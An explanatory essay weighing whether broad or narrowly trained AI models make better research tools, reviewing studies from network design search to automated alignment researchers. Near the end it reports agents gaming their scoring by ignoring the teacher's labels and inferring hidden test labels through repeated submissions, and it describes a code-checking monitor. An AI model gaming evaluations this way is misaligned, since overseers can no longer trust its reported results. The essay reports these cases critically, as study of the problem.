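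They kept the total number of training tokens, *T*, fixed and varied the number used in the shared stage, *S*. Each specialist then receives another (*T* − *S*)/16 tokens on its own topic. The groups are about the same size, so roughly *S*/16 of the tokens in the shared stage were already on that topic. In total, each specialist therefore sees

*S*/16 + (*T* − *S*)/16 = *T*/16

tokens on its own topic, however long the shared stage is. A longer shared stage mainly changes how much the specialist reads about the other 15 topics. Seto and colleagues don't describe their experiment as a test of transfer, but it works as one, with the reservation that a specialist with a longer shared stage has also had more training overall.

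The experiments used models with 1.3 billion weights and training budgets of 120, 240 and 360 billion tokens. Specialists trained without a shared stage did much worse than a single model trained on everything, so training on other topics helped. But the specialists did best when the shared stage ended partway through the budget.

In a larger run with 720 billion tokens, the shared stage used 340 billion. Each specialist was trained on a total of about 364 billion tokens, half as many as a single model trained on the full mixture. The specialists still scored 1.5–2% higher on questions about general knowledge and reasoning. They were also better at predicting specialised text, with the largest gains on legal documents and scientific papers.

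An experiment with invented phone books suggests why shared training helps only up to a point. Seto and colleagues trained a tiny network to memorise two lists of 80,000 names and numbers. When the lists were identical, more shared training was always better. When the lists had half or none of their entries in common and the training budget was small, the network did best with 20–40% of the budget in the shared stage. With much more, accuracy fell towards zero because a single network couldn't hold both lists. The network probably learned the format of the entries during the short shared stage, since even lists with no common entries have the same format.

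The best amount of shared training also depends on the size of the model. Models with 125 million weights did best with no shared stage, while larger models needed more shared training before specialising helped. If this trend continued, the largest models would benefit from broad training for much longer. Seto and colleagues only split models of up to 2.7 billion weights, though, so this is a long extrapolation.

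It is also unclear what models learned from one topic that helped with others. Seto and colleagues give grammar as an example of something every topic needs. A model for machine-learning research has to learn English, but it might learn it as well from engineering manuals as from court judgments. The benefit of a shared training stage therefore doesn't show that legal or medical text contributes anything specific to research.

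### Mathematics by imitation and by reinforcement learning

A model already knows English before post-training starts, so shared grammar can't explain much of what post-training does. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) asked whether training on mathematics carries over to other reasoning tasks, such as science questions, programming and planning, and to tasks that need less reasoning, such as conversation and following instructions.

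How well the models did outside mathematics depended largely on whether developers had used reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked solutions. Across model sizes and families, those trained by reinforcement learning did much better. Models trained by imitation often lost abilities they had before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Published models differ in many other ways too, so Huan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on a mathematics dataset themselves.

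A plausible reason for the difference is that imitation changes the model more than it needs to. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly in its own style 30% of the time. Reinforcement learning can raise this to 60% by making those solutions more likely. A model that imitates a textbook also learns the textbook's wording, layout and habits, which can affect how it writes about everything else.

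The same subject can help or harm other skills depending on the training method, which complicates comparing a general-purpose model with a narrow one. If a model fine-tuned on mathematics gets worse at reading papers, the cause may be the narrow subject or the use of imitation training. Reinforcement learning doesn't always prevent forgetting, and a model that forgets less hasn't necessarily improved at other skills.

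### Agents trained in one environment

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), Liu, Guan and colleagues, based mainly at Meta, found that agents forgot a good deal under reinforcement learning. They trained each copy of a model with 8 billion weights in one of four simulated environments, then tested it in all four. Depending on the environment, agents had to do household chores, find products in an online shop, push a box to a target in the puzzle Sokoban, or carry out laboratory experiments.

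The table shows how often the agents succeeded. Each bold figure is for the environment where the agent trained, and is the sum of its starting score and its reported gain.

| Training | Household | Shop | Puzzle | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| Household | **82.5%** | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Shop | 17.0% | **67.0%** | 9.0% | 13.8% |
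| Puzzle | 20.0% | 34.0% | **49.8%** | 13.0% |
| Laboratory | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | **38.2%** |

The agents improved by an average of 36 points in the environments where they had trained and got worse in all the others, by an average of just over 4 points. In another set of runs from a slightly different starting model, two of six scores in environments where the agents had not trained rose, but only by 1.5 and 0.3 points. There was no control trained on unrelated material, but extra computation is unlikely to explain the falling scores.

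Training on one subject could reduce an agent's performance on a similar one. The household and laboratory tasks both involve finding and handling objects, yet household training cut success in the laboratory from 18.0% to 10.0%. Training on the abstract box puzzle did less harm. Liu and colleagues think agents keep more of their other abilities when they train in environments that require long plans and contain a lot of information to sort through. They call this evidence indicative rather than conclusive because it comes from only four environments.

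They tested part of the explanation by adding irrelevant details to what the agent saw, such as a monitor in the kitchen that displayed a shopping page. Agents trained in the shop with these distractions succeeded at 25.8% of household tasks, which they hadn't trained on, compared with 21.9% before the shop training and 17.0% for agents trained without distractions. The agents trained with distractions still scored below their starting levels on the puzzle and in the laboratory.

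The starting model in the table had been warmed up by imitating example attempts from the household, shop and laboratory. Without the warm-up, puzzle training cut success in the shop from 34.4% to 15.0%. With it, success fell only from 38.3% to 34.0%. The warm-up had the opposite effect on the puzzle, which it didn't include. Shop training cut the puzzle score from 14.1% to 9.0% in a model with the warm-up, but left it almost unchanged in a model without it. The agents mostly kept the skills they had practised directly, as one would expect if breadth came from the range of tasks covered in training.

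Writing out their reasoning step by step during training also helped agents keep their abilities in other environments, though it didn't always improve their scores in the one where they trained. Reasoning may be one of the few parts of these tasks that the environments share.

### Learning to predict what a computer will do

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the team that develops the Qwen models, reports larger gains outside the training subject. The team trained models to predict how an environment responds to an agent. The model predicts the computer's output from a command and everything that happened before it. GPT-5.2 then compares this prediction with the real output and scores it out of 100.

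In one experiment, the team trained a model with reinforcement learning on terminal commands alone and tested it on four kinds of environment. MCP is a standard for connecting models to other software.

| Environment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal (trained) | 32.8 | 47.0 |
| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 |
| Web search | 20.2 | 32.0 |
| Tools connected through MCP | 53.5 | 58.5 |

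These scores measure how well the model predicts an environment's response, not its research skill or even its ability to complete a task in that environment.

The Qwen team concludes that the model learned general principles, such as how errors spread from one step to the next. But part of the gain may come from learning something simpler, such as how much detail the judge expects. The starting model had not been trained in this kind of prediction, and the scores in the other environments rose within the first ten training steps. The team compared the model only with its starting point. Comparing it with a copy trained for the same number of steps on another subject, such as mathematics, would help show how much of the gain depended on terminal commands.

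Another experiment in the report is closer to a researcher's work. The same kind of model became a better agent after training on predictions from several environments, although that training included no tool use or function calls. Its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. Its average on BFCL v4, which tests whether models call software functions correctly, rose from 62.3 to 71.3.

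In the report's example of how prediction helps, a mail server was refusing messages to a new mailing list. Before the prediction training, the model expected the server to work out a message's route before checking the recipient, so it kept changing the routing settings until it ran out of time. After the training, it correctly predicted that the server would reject an unknown recipient before looking at the route, and it fixed the problem by adding the list's addresses to the table of known recipients.

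The researcher in the attention project also relied on a prediction when an unexpectedly low loss made her suspect a bug. If research judgment is partly prediction, as Anthropic suspects, this kind of training might improve it. But a mail server follows rules that many manuals describe, whereas a researcher has to predict the result of an experiment that nobody has run. The Qwen team didn't test whether getting better at predicting a mail server's behavior makes a model better at predicting experimental results.

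### When one model has to learn several subjects

A general-purpose model also has to learn many subjects without losing any of them. *SEAgent* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to use five computer programs, including an image editor and a word processor. The starting model, which had 7 billion weights, completed 11.3% of the test tasks.

| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| One specialist for each program | 32.2% |
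| One model trained on all five programs at once | 30.6% |
| One model that imitates the five specialists | 27.9% |
| The same model after further training on all five programs | 34.5% |

Training one model directly on all five programs worked slightly less well than training separate specialists. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern with two older training methods, where the general model was behind by 0.8 and 2.2 points. The gaps are small, and the general model did better than the specialist on the image editor, so learning five programs at once seems to cause only a little interference.

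The final model learned from about 3,500 of the specialists' successful attempts, practised on all five programs, and then beat the specialists. Sun and colleagues attribute this to common sense that carries over between programs. But the comparison doesn't establish transfer, because the final model benefited from all five specialists' training and then had more of its own. The specialists might also have improved with more practice.

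The same study has a better example of transfer. Sun and colleagues needed a judge to decide whether an agent had completed a task, so they trained a small model on 860 evaluations by GPT-4o, all from the Chrome browser. Before training, the model's precision (the share of its "success" verdicts that were right) on professional and office software was 23.5% when it saw every screenshot and 31.8% when it saw only the last one. Training raised it to 69.3%, close to GPT-4o's 70.4%. Some of this gain may come from learning to handle long series of screenshots. Even so, by imitating GPT-4o's judgments of work in one program, the model learned to judge work in others.

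Interference can be more serious when the subjects are further apart. In *PARETORSI-GYM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve small language models in mathematics, programming, medicine, finance and science. In each of five rounds, the agents searched for public training data, fine-tuned a model on their selection and looked at its scores. Wang and colleagues then tested the models on questions the agents had never seen.

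Programming and medicine improved the most, but mathematics got worse in all nine cases that Wang and colleagues tried (three agents with three models each). The losses, measured against the starting models, ranged from 0.2 points to at least 16. Since the agents chose training data for mathematics too, lack of practice may not be the reason. The models learned by imitation, and the solutions they imitated may have been worse than their own. To find out whether the medical data caused the decline, someone would have to repeat the training without it.

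The largest gain in medicine took one model from 23.7% to 38.5%. Wang and colleagues point out that this model often failed to end its answers with the letter of an option, so part of the improvement came from learning the test's format.

Wang and colleagues also report that one round was rarely the best for every subject. In 43 of 45 combinations of agent, model and subject, some other round beat the one that the agent would have selected, by an average of 2.0 points. But if all five rounds were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the selected round would score highest in one case out of five, so another round would still beat it in about 36 of the 45. They also picked the best rounds by their test scores, which exaggerates the average gap. The losses in mathematics are stronger evidence that improving several subjects at once is hard.

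### Size and money

General-purpose models may also be ahead of narrow tools because companies have spent more on them. If spending explains the lead, a company that put the same computing power, data and staff into a model for machine-learning research would get a better research tool.

The controlled studies rule out some forms of this explanation, because they compare models of the same size.

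| Study | What the comparison holds fixed | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Seto and colleagues | Total training tokens, and the size of the model that answers | Predicting text and answering questions |
| Liu and colleagues | Starting model and number of training steps | Tasks in simulated environments |
| *Qwen-AgentWorld* | Starting model | Predicting computer output, and agent tasks |
| Sun and colleagues | Starting model | Tasks in five computer programs |
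| Wang and colleagues | Starting model and limits on training data | Exam questions and short programs |

Only the study by Seto and colleagues directly compares broad and specialised training with the same total budget. It also found that, for the same training compute, 16 specialists, each with 2.7 billion weights, scored 0.6% higher than one general model with 6.7 billion. Only one specialist answers each question, but storing all 16 takes 43 billion weights, so it's debatable which system is larger.

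In other results, larger models without suitable training did worse than smaller models with it. In the study by Sun and colleagues, a version of the starting model with 72 billion weights completed 15.0% of the tasks, less than half as many as the specialists with 7 billion. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, after the full training programme, a model with 35 billion weights scored 56.4 at predicting computer output. A model from the same family with 397 billion weights scored 54.7 without that training and 58.7 with it. Size and specialised training both helped, but the training helped slightly more than an elevenfold increase in size.

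This somewhat supports the investment explanation, since it suggests that well-funded training for a particular task can achieve a lot. But all these specialised models started as general-purpose ones, so their success doesn't show that a developer could skip broad training. General-purpose models also did well on the test. GPT-5.4 scored 58.3, less than half a point behind the best Qwen model, which was trained specifically for this kind of prediction.

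Breadth may also be the reason for the investment. Suppose a language model could serve 20 professions, each of which would pay enough to justify $100 million of development. A company could then spend $2 billion on a general-purpose model but only $100 million on one for machine-learning researchers. Even if each dollar spent on the narrow model improved research skill ten times as much, the general-purpose model would be twice as good at research by this crude measure. Its breadth would have caused this lead by attracting more customers, without any transfer between subjects.

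### Testing transfer to research

None of the studies in the table measures transfer to research tasks. Their closest tests involve working at the command line and predicting what a program will do, which cover parts of building and running an experiment. They don't include choosing a question, designing a fair comparison or explaining an unexpected result. Developers have also fine-tuned models directly on research tasks, but this mainly shows how much practice on those tasks can help.

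A proper test would compare two models of the same size and computing budget. One would train on text from every subject, and the other on machine-learning papers, code, mathematics and enough ordinary text to understand instructions. Both would then get the same post-training and scaffold and work on the same research problems. The experimenter would need to score each component task separately, because broad reading might help a model interpret results without helping it write a fast attention routine. Training more models on the broad collection, each with one subject removed, would show which subjects matter.

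The narrow model might have to be trained on the same papers many times because there is too little good text, which would put it at a disadvantage unrelated to transfer. The boundary of the subject is also uncertain, since machine-learning researchers borrow ideas from statistics, physics and neuroscience. And the models would have to be large enough to do some research, so even one pair would be expensive. A cheaper version could use small models and test only the easier component tasks, but Seto and colleagues found that the best amount of shared training changes with model size, so the result might not hold for the models that researchers use.

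## What specialised research tools have achieved

Without a controlled comparison of broad and narrow training, the best evidence for narrow tools is what they have achieved. Some successful tools produce only one form of output, and others apply a general-purpose model to a single goal. Models trained mostly on one subject have had less lasting success, except where developers added the specialised training to a strong general-purpose model.

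### Searching for a network design

Before language models could write useful code, automating machine-learning research mostly meant automated search. In hyperparameter tuning, a program tries different settings for a training run and keeps the best. Grid search tries every combination from a list, while Bayesian optimisation fits a fast statistical model to earlier results and uses it to choose the next settings.

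Most of these methods search a list of settings with a fixed length. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to search for the design of the network itself, whose description can be long or short. Their system repeats four steps:

1. **Propose:** a small network, the controller, describes a design one choice at a time, including the size and number of the filters in each layer and which earlier layers feed into it.
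2. **Train:** a program builds this network and trains it on 45,000 small photographs.
3. **Score:** the program tests the network on 5,000 other photographs. The reward *R* is the best accuracy from the last five passes through the training data, cubed. Cubing makes a rise from 90% to 91% count about three times as much as a rise from 50% to 51%.
4. **Update:** training changes the controller so that choices from better designs become more likely.

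For each choice *a*, the update moves the controller's weights in the direction

(*R* − *b*) ∇ log P(*a* | earlier choices),

where *b* is a running average of past rewards. If a design scores above this average, its choices become more likely, and if it scores below, they become less likely.

Zoph and Le's search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) says this took two weeks, while *AutoML* (2019) says 28 days, so the total was either 11,200 or 22,400 processor-days. After some further tuning, the best network misclassified 3.65% of the test photographs, slightly more than the 3.46% misclassified by the best human design in their comparison. Later methods reduced the computation needed by treating every candidate as part of one large network, so that candidates share weights and don't each have to train from scratch.

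People still had to define the search space. Zoph and Le chose the type of layer, the data and the measure of success. In one version, the controller then chose from four filter heights, four widths and four numbers of filters for each layer. That gives 64 options per layer and about 10²⁷ designs with 15 layers, even before counting the possible connections, but all of these designs were image networks of the same general kind. The controller could not have produced a network built from attention layers, because the search space didn't include them. In 2017, researchers at Google designed by hand the Transformer, the attention-based network behind today's language models.

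### General-purpose models in a narrow loop

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, replaced the controller with a language model that writes code. To use their system, FunSearch, people first write an evaluator, which is a program that scores any candidate solution. They usually also write a skeleton, a nearly complete program with one function left to improve. FunSearch then runs an evolutionary loop:

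1. It picks two earlier versions of the function, favouring short ones with high scores, and puts them in a prompt in order of score.
2. The language model writes the next version.
3. The evaluator runs the program with the new function in it.
4. FunSearch discards programs that fail or take too long, and stores the others with their scores.

FunSearch never changes its language model's weights, so all the progress is in the growing collection of programs. It divides this collection into "islands" that develop separately. Every four hours, it clears the worst half of the islands and restarts each from a good program on another island. This gives a weak design some time to improve, whereas the agent that Safdar and Saadeldin studied had to discard every change that didn't help immediately.

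With about a million samples from its language model, FunSearch solved some problems better than anyone had before. One problem is to choose as many points as possible in a grid with three positions along each dimension, so that no three points lie on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, the largest known at the time. It also found a rule for packing items into bins as they arrive. In a test with 100,000 items, the rule used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% more for a standard rule.

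Google DeepMind then extended the loop from single functions to whole programs. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the new system made a matrix-multiplication kernel for the company's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have taken about 5% of the training time, which is the most that speeding it up could save. Still, 1% of a very large training run is worth a lot of money. The system also sped up FlashAttention, a widely used routine for computing attention, by up to 32.5%.

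A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the payments company Klarna had used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The size of this gain depends on how efficient Klarna's code was to begin with. All these figures come from the company that sells access to AlphaEvolve.

These results support the case for narrow tools because they depend so much on the loop. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think that their model made little use of information about the problem and mainly supplied varied, valid programs, some of which contained interesting ideas. Their results didn't depend much on which model they used, as long as it had trained on enough code. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that an open-source system of the same kind matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

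The same results also suggest that broad training is useful. In older evolutionary methods, experts had to design a list of possible changes for each type of problem, and the program applied them at random. A language model has learned common patterns from a huge amount of human-written code, so it can suggest sensible changes to almost any program. AlphaEvolve, which uses general-purpose Gemini models, even outperformed AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system built only for matrix multiplication. For 4 × 4 matrices, AlphaTensor had found improvements only in binary arithmetic. AlphaEvolve found a better method for complex numbers, which Google DeepMind describes as an advance on an algorithm from 1969. The comparison isn't controlled, since AlphaEvolve is also newer.

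People have to specify what they want from AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the user typically supplies the evaluator, which scores candidate solutions. Google DeepMind says it tested the system on more than 50 mathematical problems and set up most of the experiments within hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used it spent many months discovering hidden constraints and finding scores that led to valid solutions. The mathematical experiments may have been faster to set up because many mathematical problems come with an obvious score.

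### Models trained on one subject

Meta trained Galactica (2022), a model with 120 billion weights, on scientific papers, textbooks and reference works instead of the general web. It scored 20.4% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 8.8% for Google's general-purpose PaLM, which was more than four times as large. But a version of PaLM that Google had already trained further on mathematical text scored about 34%. Galactica also wrote convincing nonsense with invented references, and Meta withdrew its public demonstration after three days.

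BloombergGPT (2023) had 50 billion weights, and about half of its training text was financial. It beat open general-purpose models, including some larger ones, on financial tests. GPT-4 came out in the same month and did better on most of the financial tests given to both. This may reflect OpenAI's larger investment more than the value of broad training.

Specialised coding models have similarly become less prominent. FunSearch used Codey, a version of Google's general-purpose PaLM 2 further trained on code, whereas AlphaEvolve uses ordinary Gemini models. DeepSeek merged its separate chat and coding models in 2024. By 2026, general-purpose models from OpenAI and Anthropic led the research benchmarks that require coding, such as PaperBenchX and ARE-bench. Developers still train models specially for code, but usually start from a general-purpose one.

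### Predicting which idea will work

Narrow training has done better when developers added it to a strong general-purpose model. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of two research ideas would work better. They took pairs of methods that a conference paper had compared on at least three benchmarks and described them without the results. The right answer was the method that won on more benchmarks.

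Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas and gave it a tool that finds and summarises earlier papers. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea from after GPT-4.1's training cutoff. For a smaller test on language-model research, they recruited 25 experts and had five judge each pair.

| Test | Who made the prediction | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1,585 published pairs | GPT-4.1 with the search tool, not fine-tuned | 51.9% |
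| | Fine-tuned system | 77.0% |
| 45 of these pairs | Majority of five experts | 48.9% |
| | Best expert on each topic | 60.0% |
| | Fine-tuned system | 64.4% |
| 33 unpublished pairs | Fine-tuned system | 63.6% |

The comparison with the experts is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The system got 29 of the 45 pairs right, and the experts' majority vote got 22. That gap is about 1.5 standard errors if we treat the two sets of answers as independent. The experts also spent an average of nine minutes on each pair. On the unpublished pairs, the system got 21 of 33 right, and someone guessing at random would do at least as well about 8% of the time.

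The 77.0% comes from a much larger test, but the scoring complicates the comparison with models that had no fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues showed the models every pair in both orders and counted an answer as wrong if it changed with the order. Suppose a model changes its answer on 30 of 100 pairs and gets 52 of the other 70 right. It scores 52%, which looks like guessing, although 74% of its consistent answers are right. Fine-tuning may therefore have raised the score partly by making the answers more consistent.

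The system's accuracy also depended on which model was fine-tuned. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned the older GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4.1 on the same pairs, its accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 53.7%. They suspect that GPT-4.1 did better because of its stronger reasoning and greater knowledge of recent research.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small fine-tuned models can match or beat the best general-purpose models at comparing research ideas to predict which will succeed. It does not show how much this would help someone choose ideas in practice.

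*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used more than 2,600 records of real experiments that took over 171,000 hours on H100 graphics processors. Knowledge drawn from earlier experiments helped models rank new changes to the same training or inference setup. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement, rose by 0.27. When the models chose which changes to test over several rounds, the best improvement they found was 15.8% larger with this knowledge. Adding the knowledge could help more than switching to a different model, which supports the view that research judgment comes partly from experience.

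### Training small models to run experiments

In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) trained small models to carry out experiments, using tasks that GPT-5 had written. GPT-5 proposed 1,000 topics, and a program found suitable data for 914 of them. GPT-5 then wrote the starting code and a scoring program for each task, tried them out and repaired or rewrote the code when it failed. This produced 555 working tasks. GPT-5 attempted each task up to 256 times, and the small models learned to imitate about 17,000 of its better attempts.

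The table shows average scores over three runs on two benchmarks of machine-learning tasks, before and after this training.

| Model | MLGym | MLAgentBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 0.911 → 0.963 | 0.000 → 0.101 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 0.892 → 0.973 | 0.044 → 0.215 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion weights | 0.929 → 0.984 | 0.126 → 0.420 |

On MLGym, the smallest model scored higher after training than the largest did before training. Much of the improvement came from simply producing a valid solution. For example, the smallest model failed all three attempts at a maze task before training and succeeded every time afterwards. But it got worse at some other tasks. Its accuracy at judging how the meanings of two sentences are related fell from 83% to 54%.

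The small models learned mainly from GPT-5, so these gains also depend on a general-purpose model. When Cai and colleagues instead used attempts by Qwen3-32B, an open model, the model with 8 billion weights gained an average of only 3.0% on MLGym. Almost all of that gain came from one of three runs, and the trained model did worse in another. Cai and colleagues also note that imitation teaches a model to carry out and refine experiments but doesn't directly reward exploration or new ideas.

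### General coding agents with better instructions

Zimmer and colleagues argue that agents can do useful research without a specialised system built from scratch. They wrote each of their ten rules for coding agents in response to a mistake they had seen. One agent ran out of memory and concluded that its method could not work on large models, but the cause was a single unnecessary matrix. One rule is therefore to treat a crash as a bug, not as evidence against the idea. Another agent reduced the number of test examples to save time, which happened to improve its results, so a second rule forbids changes to the evaluation.

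In one of six case studies, Zimmer and colleagues asked an agent to repair a method for pruning, which makes a language model smaller by removing some of its weights. The agent found that the mathematics behind the method was wrong. While investigating, it noticed that pruning weakened some parts of the network far more than others, and it wrote a ten-line correction for the remaining weights. This lowered perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same loss, by 18–50% in models of five sizes. A search program that could only choose which weights to remove could not have found this correction. But the six case studies can't show how a specialised system would have done on the same problems.

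*AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) made a more direct comparison, between an agent with only its usual tools and the same agent with added scripts and detailed instructions for preparing data, training, evaluating the result and keeping records. In both cases, the agent had ten hours and one graphics processor to improve a small pretrained model. With the additions, GPT-5.4's score rose from 23.2 to 26.9, and that of the weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 12.1 to 19.6. Both were still far below the 51.1 scored by the versions that the small models' own developers had post-trained.

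The parts of this interface also depended on one another. In a test with one of the small models, GPT-5.4 scored 26.7 with its usual tools and 32.6 with the whole interface, but only 20.2 when Yu and colleagues removed the training part. The two studies are consistent, since both improved the instructions given to general-purpose models and neither needed a model with narrow training. Yu and colleagues show that detailed advice about the task can help.

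This also applies to many systems that divide research among "specialist agents", such as pAI/MSc. A literature agent and a statistics agent may be the same model with different prompts and tools, so they are likely to share any weakness from the model's training. The success of these systems isn't evidence that narrow training works.

### When narrow tools win

Romera-Paredes and colleagues list three conditions under which FunSearch works best. The evaluator has to be fast, the score has to show how much better one solution is than another, and people have to be able to isolate the part of the program that needs improving. Proofs are a poor fit because it is unclear how to score one that is nearly right. The other successful tools worked under similar conditions, with an automatic score, choices that people had fixed in advance and many repetitions.

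| Source | Score | What people or other programs fixed in advance | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | Accuracy on held-back photographs | Types of layer and their options | 12,800 networks |
| Romera-Paredes and colleagues | The evaluator's score | The problem and the skeleton | About a million programs |
| Wen and colleagues | Which method won in a published comparison | Two ideas and a set of benchmarks | 6,000 training pairs |
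| Cai and colleagues | Each task's scoring program | The task, data and starting code | About 34,000 attempts |

Repeated runs matter because success can be rare. Only 4 of 140 FunSearch runs found the set of 512 points. At that rate, ten runs would have about a 25% chance of finding it, and it would take about 104 runs to reach 95%. Repeating runs works only because the evaluator can detect a good result without human help.

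This approach also works only when each attempt is quick enough. The comparison in the attention project took four days, so 12,800 comparisons on the same hardware would take 140 years. Writing the fast attention routine suits a narrow tool much better, because a program can check the routine's output and time it within seconds.

Wen and colleagues could train on thousands of research results only because other people had already paid for the experiments.

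## Alignment research, and whether a narrower AI could do it

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. In some of this work, a program can score each attempt within an hour or so, which suits the repeated search that narrow tools do well. In other parts, experts can't agree on what a good result would look like.

Alignment researchers also have a reason to want a narrower assistant, and it doesn't apply to most other research. Anyone who uses an AI to make other AI systems trustworthy has to trust the assistant or be able to check its work. An assistant with fewer abilities might be easier to trust, provided it can still do the research.

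### Three kinds of work

In empirical training studies, researchers change a model's training and measure how its behaviour changes. One common target is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated belief even when it is false. A researcher might collect questions, add a wrong belief to each, train the model on better answers and test it on new questions. Most of this is ordinary machine-learning research. Jan Leike, who helped write OpenAI's 2022 alignment plan, said that year that empirical alignment researchers spend most of their time on such work.

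The score needs more interpretation than an average loss does, though. If the user is wrong on every test question, a model that always contradicts the user gets full marks. The researcher has to notice this and add questions where the user is right.

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a network. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model internally distinguishes true statements from false ones. She records the numbers in one layer as the model reads each statement. If **h** is this list of numbers, a simple classifier called a probe calculates

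*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(**w** · **h** + *b*))),

and training adjusts **w** and *b* until *p* is high for true statements and low for false ones. If the probe is right about 95% of new statements, she still doesn't know what it detects. Most of the false statements may contain the word "not", in which case the probe may only detect negation. She can test it on true statements with "not" in them, or add a multiple of **w** to **h** and see whether the model's answers change. No answer key exists for the inside of a network, so she has to judge when she has ruled out enough other explanations.

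Researchers doing conceptual work ask, for example, what would count as an aligned system, or whether a method that works today would still work on a model more capable than its supervisors. Their results are mostly arguments and definitions, with some theorems about idealised agents. The table gives examples of the component tasks in all three kinds of work.

| Phase | Empirical training | Interpretability | Conceptual work |
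|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | Which failure to fix | Which behaviour to explain | Which assumption about future systems to examine |
| Design | Benchmarks and a control | Examples that separate rival explanations | Definitions and test cases |
| Build | Training data and code | Code that records and changes internal values | A mathematical model, if one helps |
| Run | Training jobs | Probes and interventions | Often nothing |
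| Analyse | Whether behaviour improved outside the benchmark | Whether the explanation is right | Whether the assumptions are realistic |
| Communicate | A method that others can repeat | Evidence for and against the explanation | An argument that critics can check |

An agent that is good at ordinary machine-learning research should be able to help with the building and running in the first two columns. It can help much less with the last column, where most of the work is judgment.

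### A weak teacher and a strong student

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues found a way to score work on one alignment problem, which is that people may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In the experiment, a small model (the teacher) stands in for the people and a larger one (the student) for the more capable system. The teacher labels training examples and makes many mistakes, and the student has to learn from these labels without learning the mistakes.

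In the main task, the models had to judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The score is the performance gap recovered,

PGR = (*s* − *s*ₜ) / (*s*ᵢ − *s*ₜ),

where *s* is the student's score, *s*ₜ is the teacher's and *s*ᵢ is what the student would achieve with correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the ideal student 80%, a student that scores 70% has recovered half of the gap.

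Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. They proposed ideas, ran experiments, and shared code and findings. One method, which recovered 93%, used a probe to look inside the student for a difference between right and wrong answers, without correct labels. It then gave more weight to the teacher's labels when the probe agreed with them.

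The comparison favoured the agents in several ways. They worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working eight hours a day would have put in 112. The people tuned existing methods, but the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many answers as they liked for scoring, so they could keep whatever happened to do well on the test data.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that, on other tasks, the best method recovered 94% of the gap in judging mathematical answers and 47% in judging code. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher at judging code.

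Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training software. The gain was 0.5 points, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method in its summary, but according to the technical report, it had recovered 78% of the gap. The method that recovered 97% may therefore never have been tested at that scale.

The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. Others worked out hidden test labels by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score went up. The researchers had to find such entries before they could disqualify them.

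### Ten failures with public benchmarks

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, extended this approach to ten problems that researchers already measure. These include sycophancy, deception, privacy violations and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open model by repeating these steps:

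1. **Choose:** the agent reads a shared survey of the literature and the results so far, picks a method and writes a short paper about it before seeing any results.
2. **Get approval:** a monitor, also running Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code. It rejects methods that use benchmark data or training examples written by a stronger model.
3. **Train:** the agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
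4. **Score:** a separate program tests the model and posts the result for all five agents to read.

The agents worked for up to 48 hours. The program scored each model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. It then took the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps, the ordinary average is 63%, but the geometric mean is (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1)^(1/3), or 43%. A method that fails to improve the score on even one benchmark gets zero overall, so an agent can't succeed by concentrating on the easy ones.

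A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, meaning that the trained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's. This rule is lenient, since on a 500-question test with scores near 60%, a model could lose about 8 percentage points and still pass.

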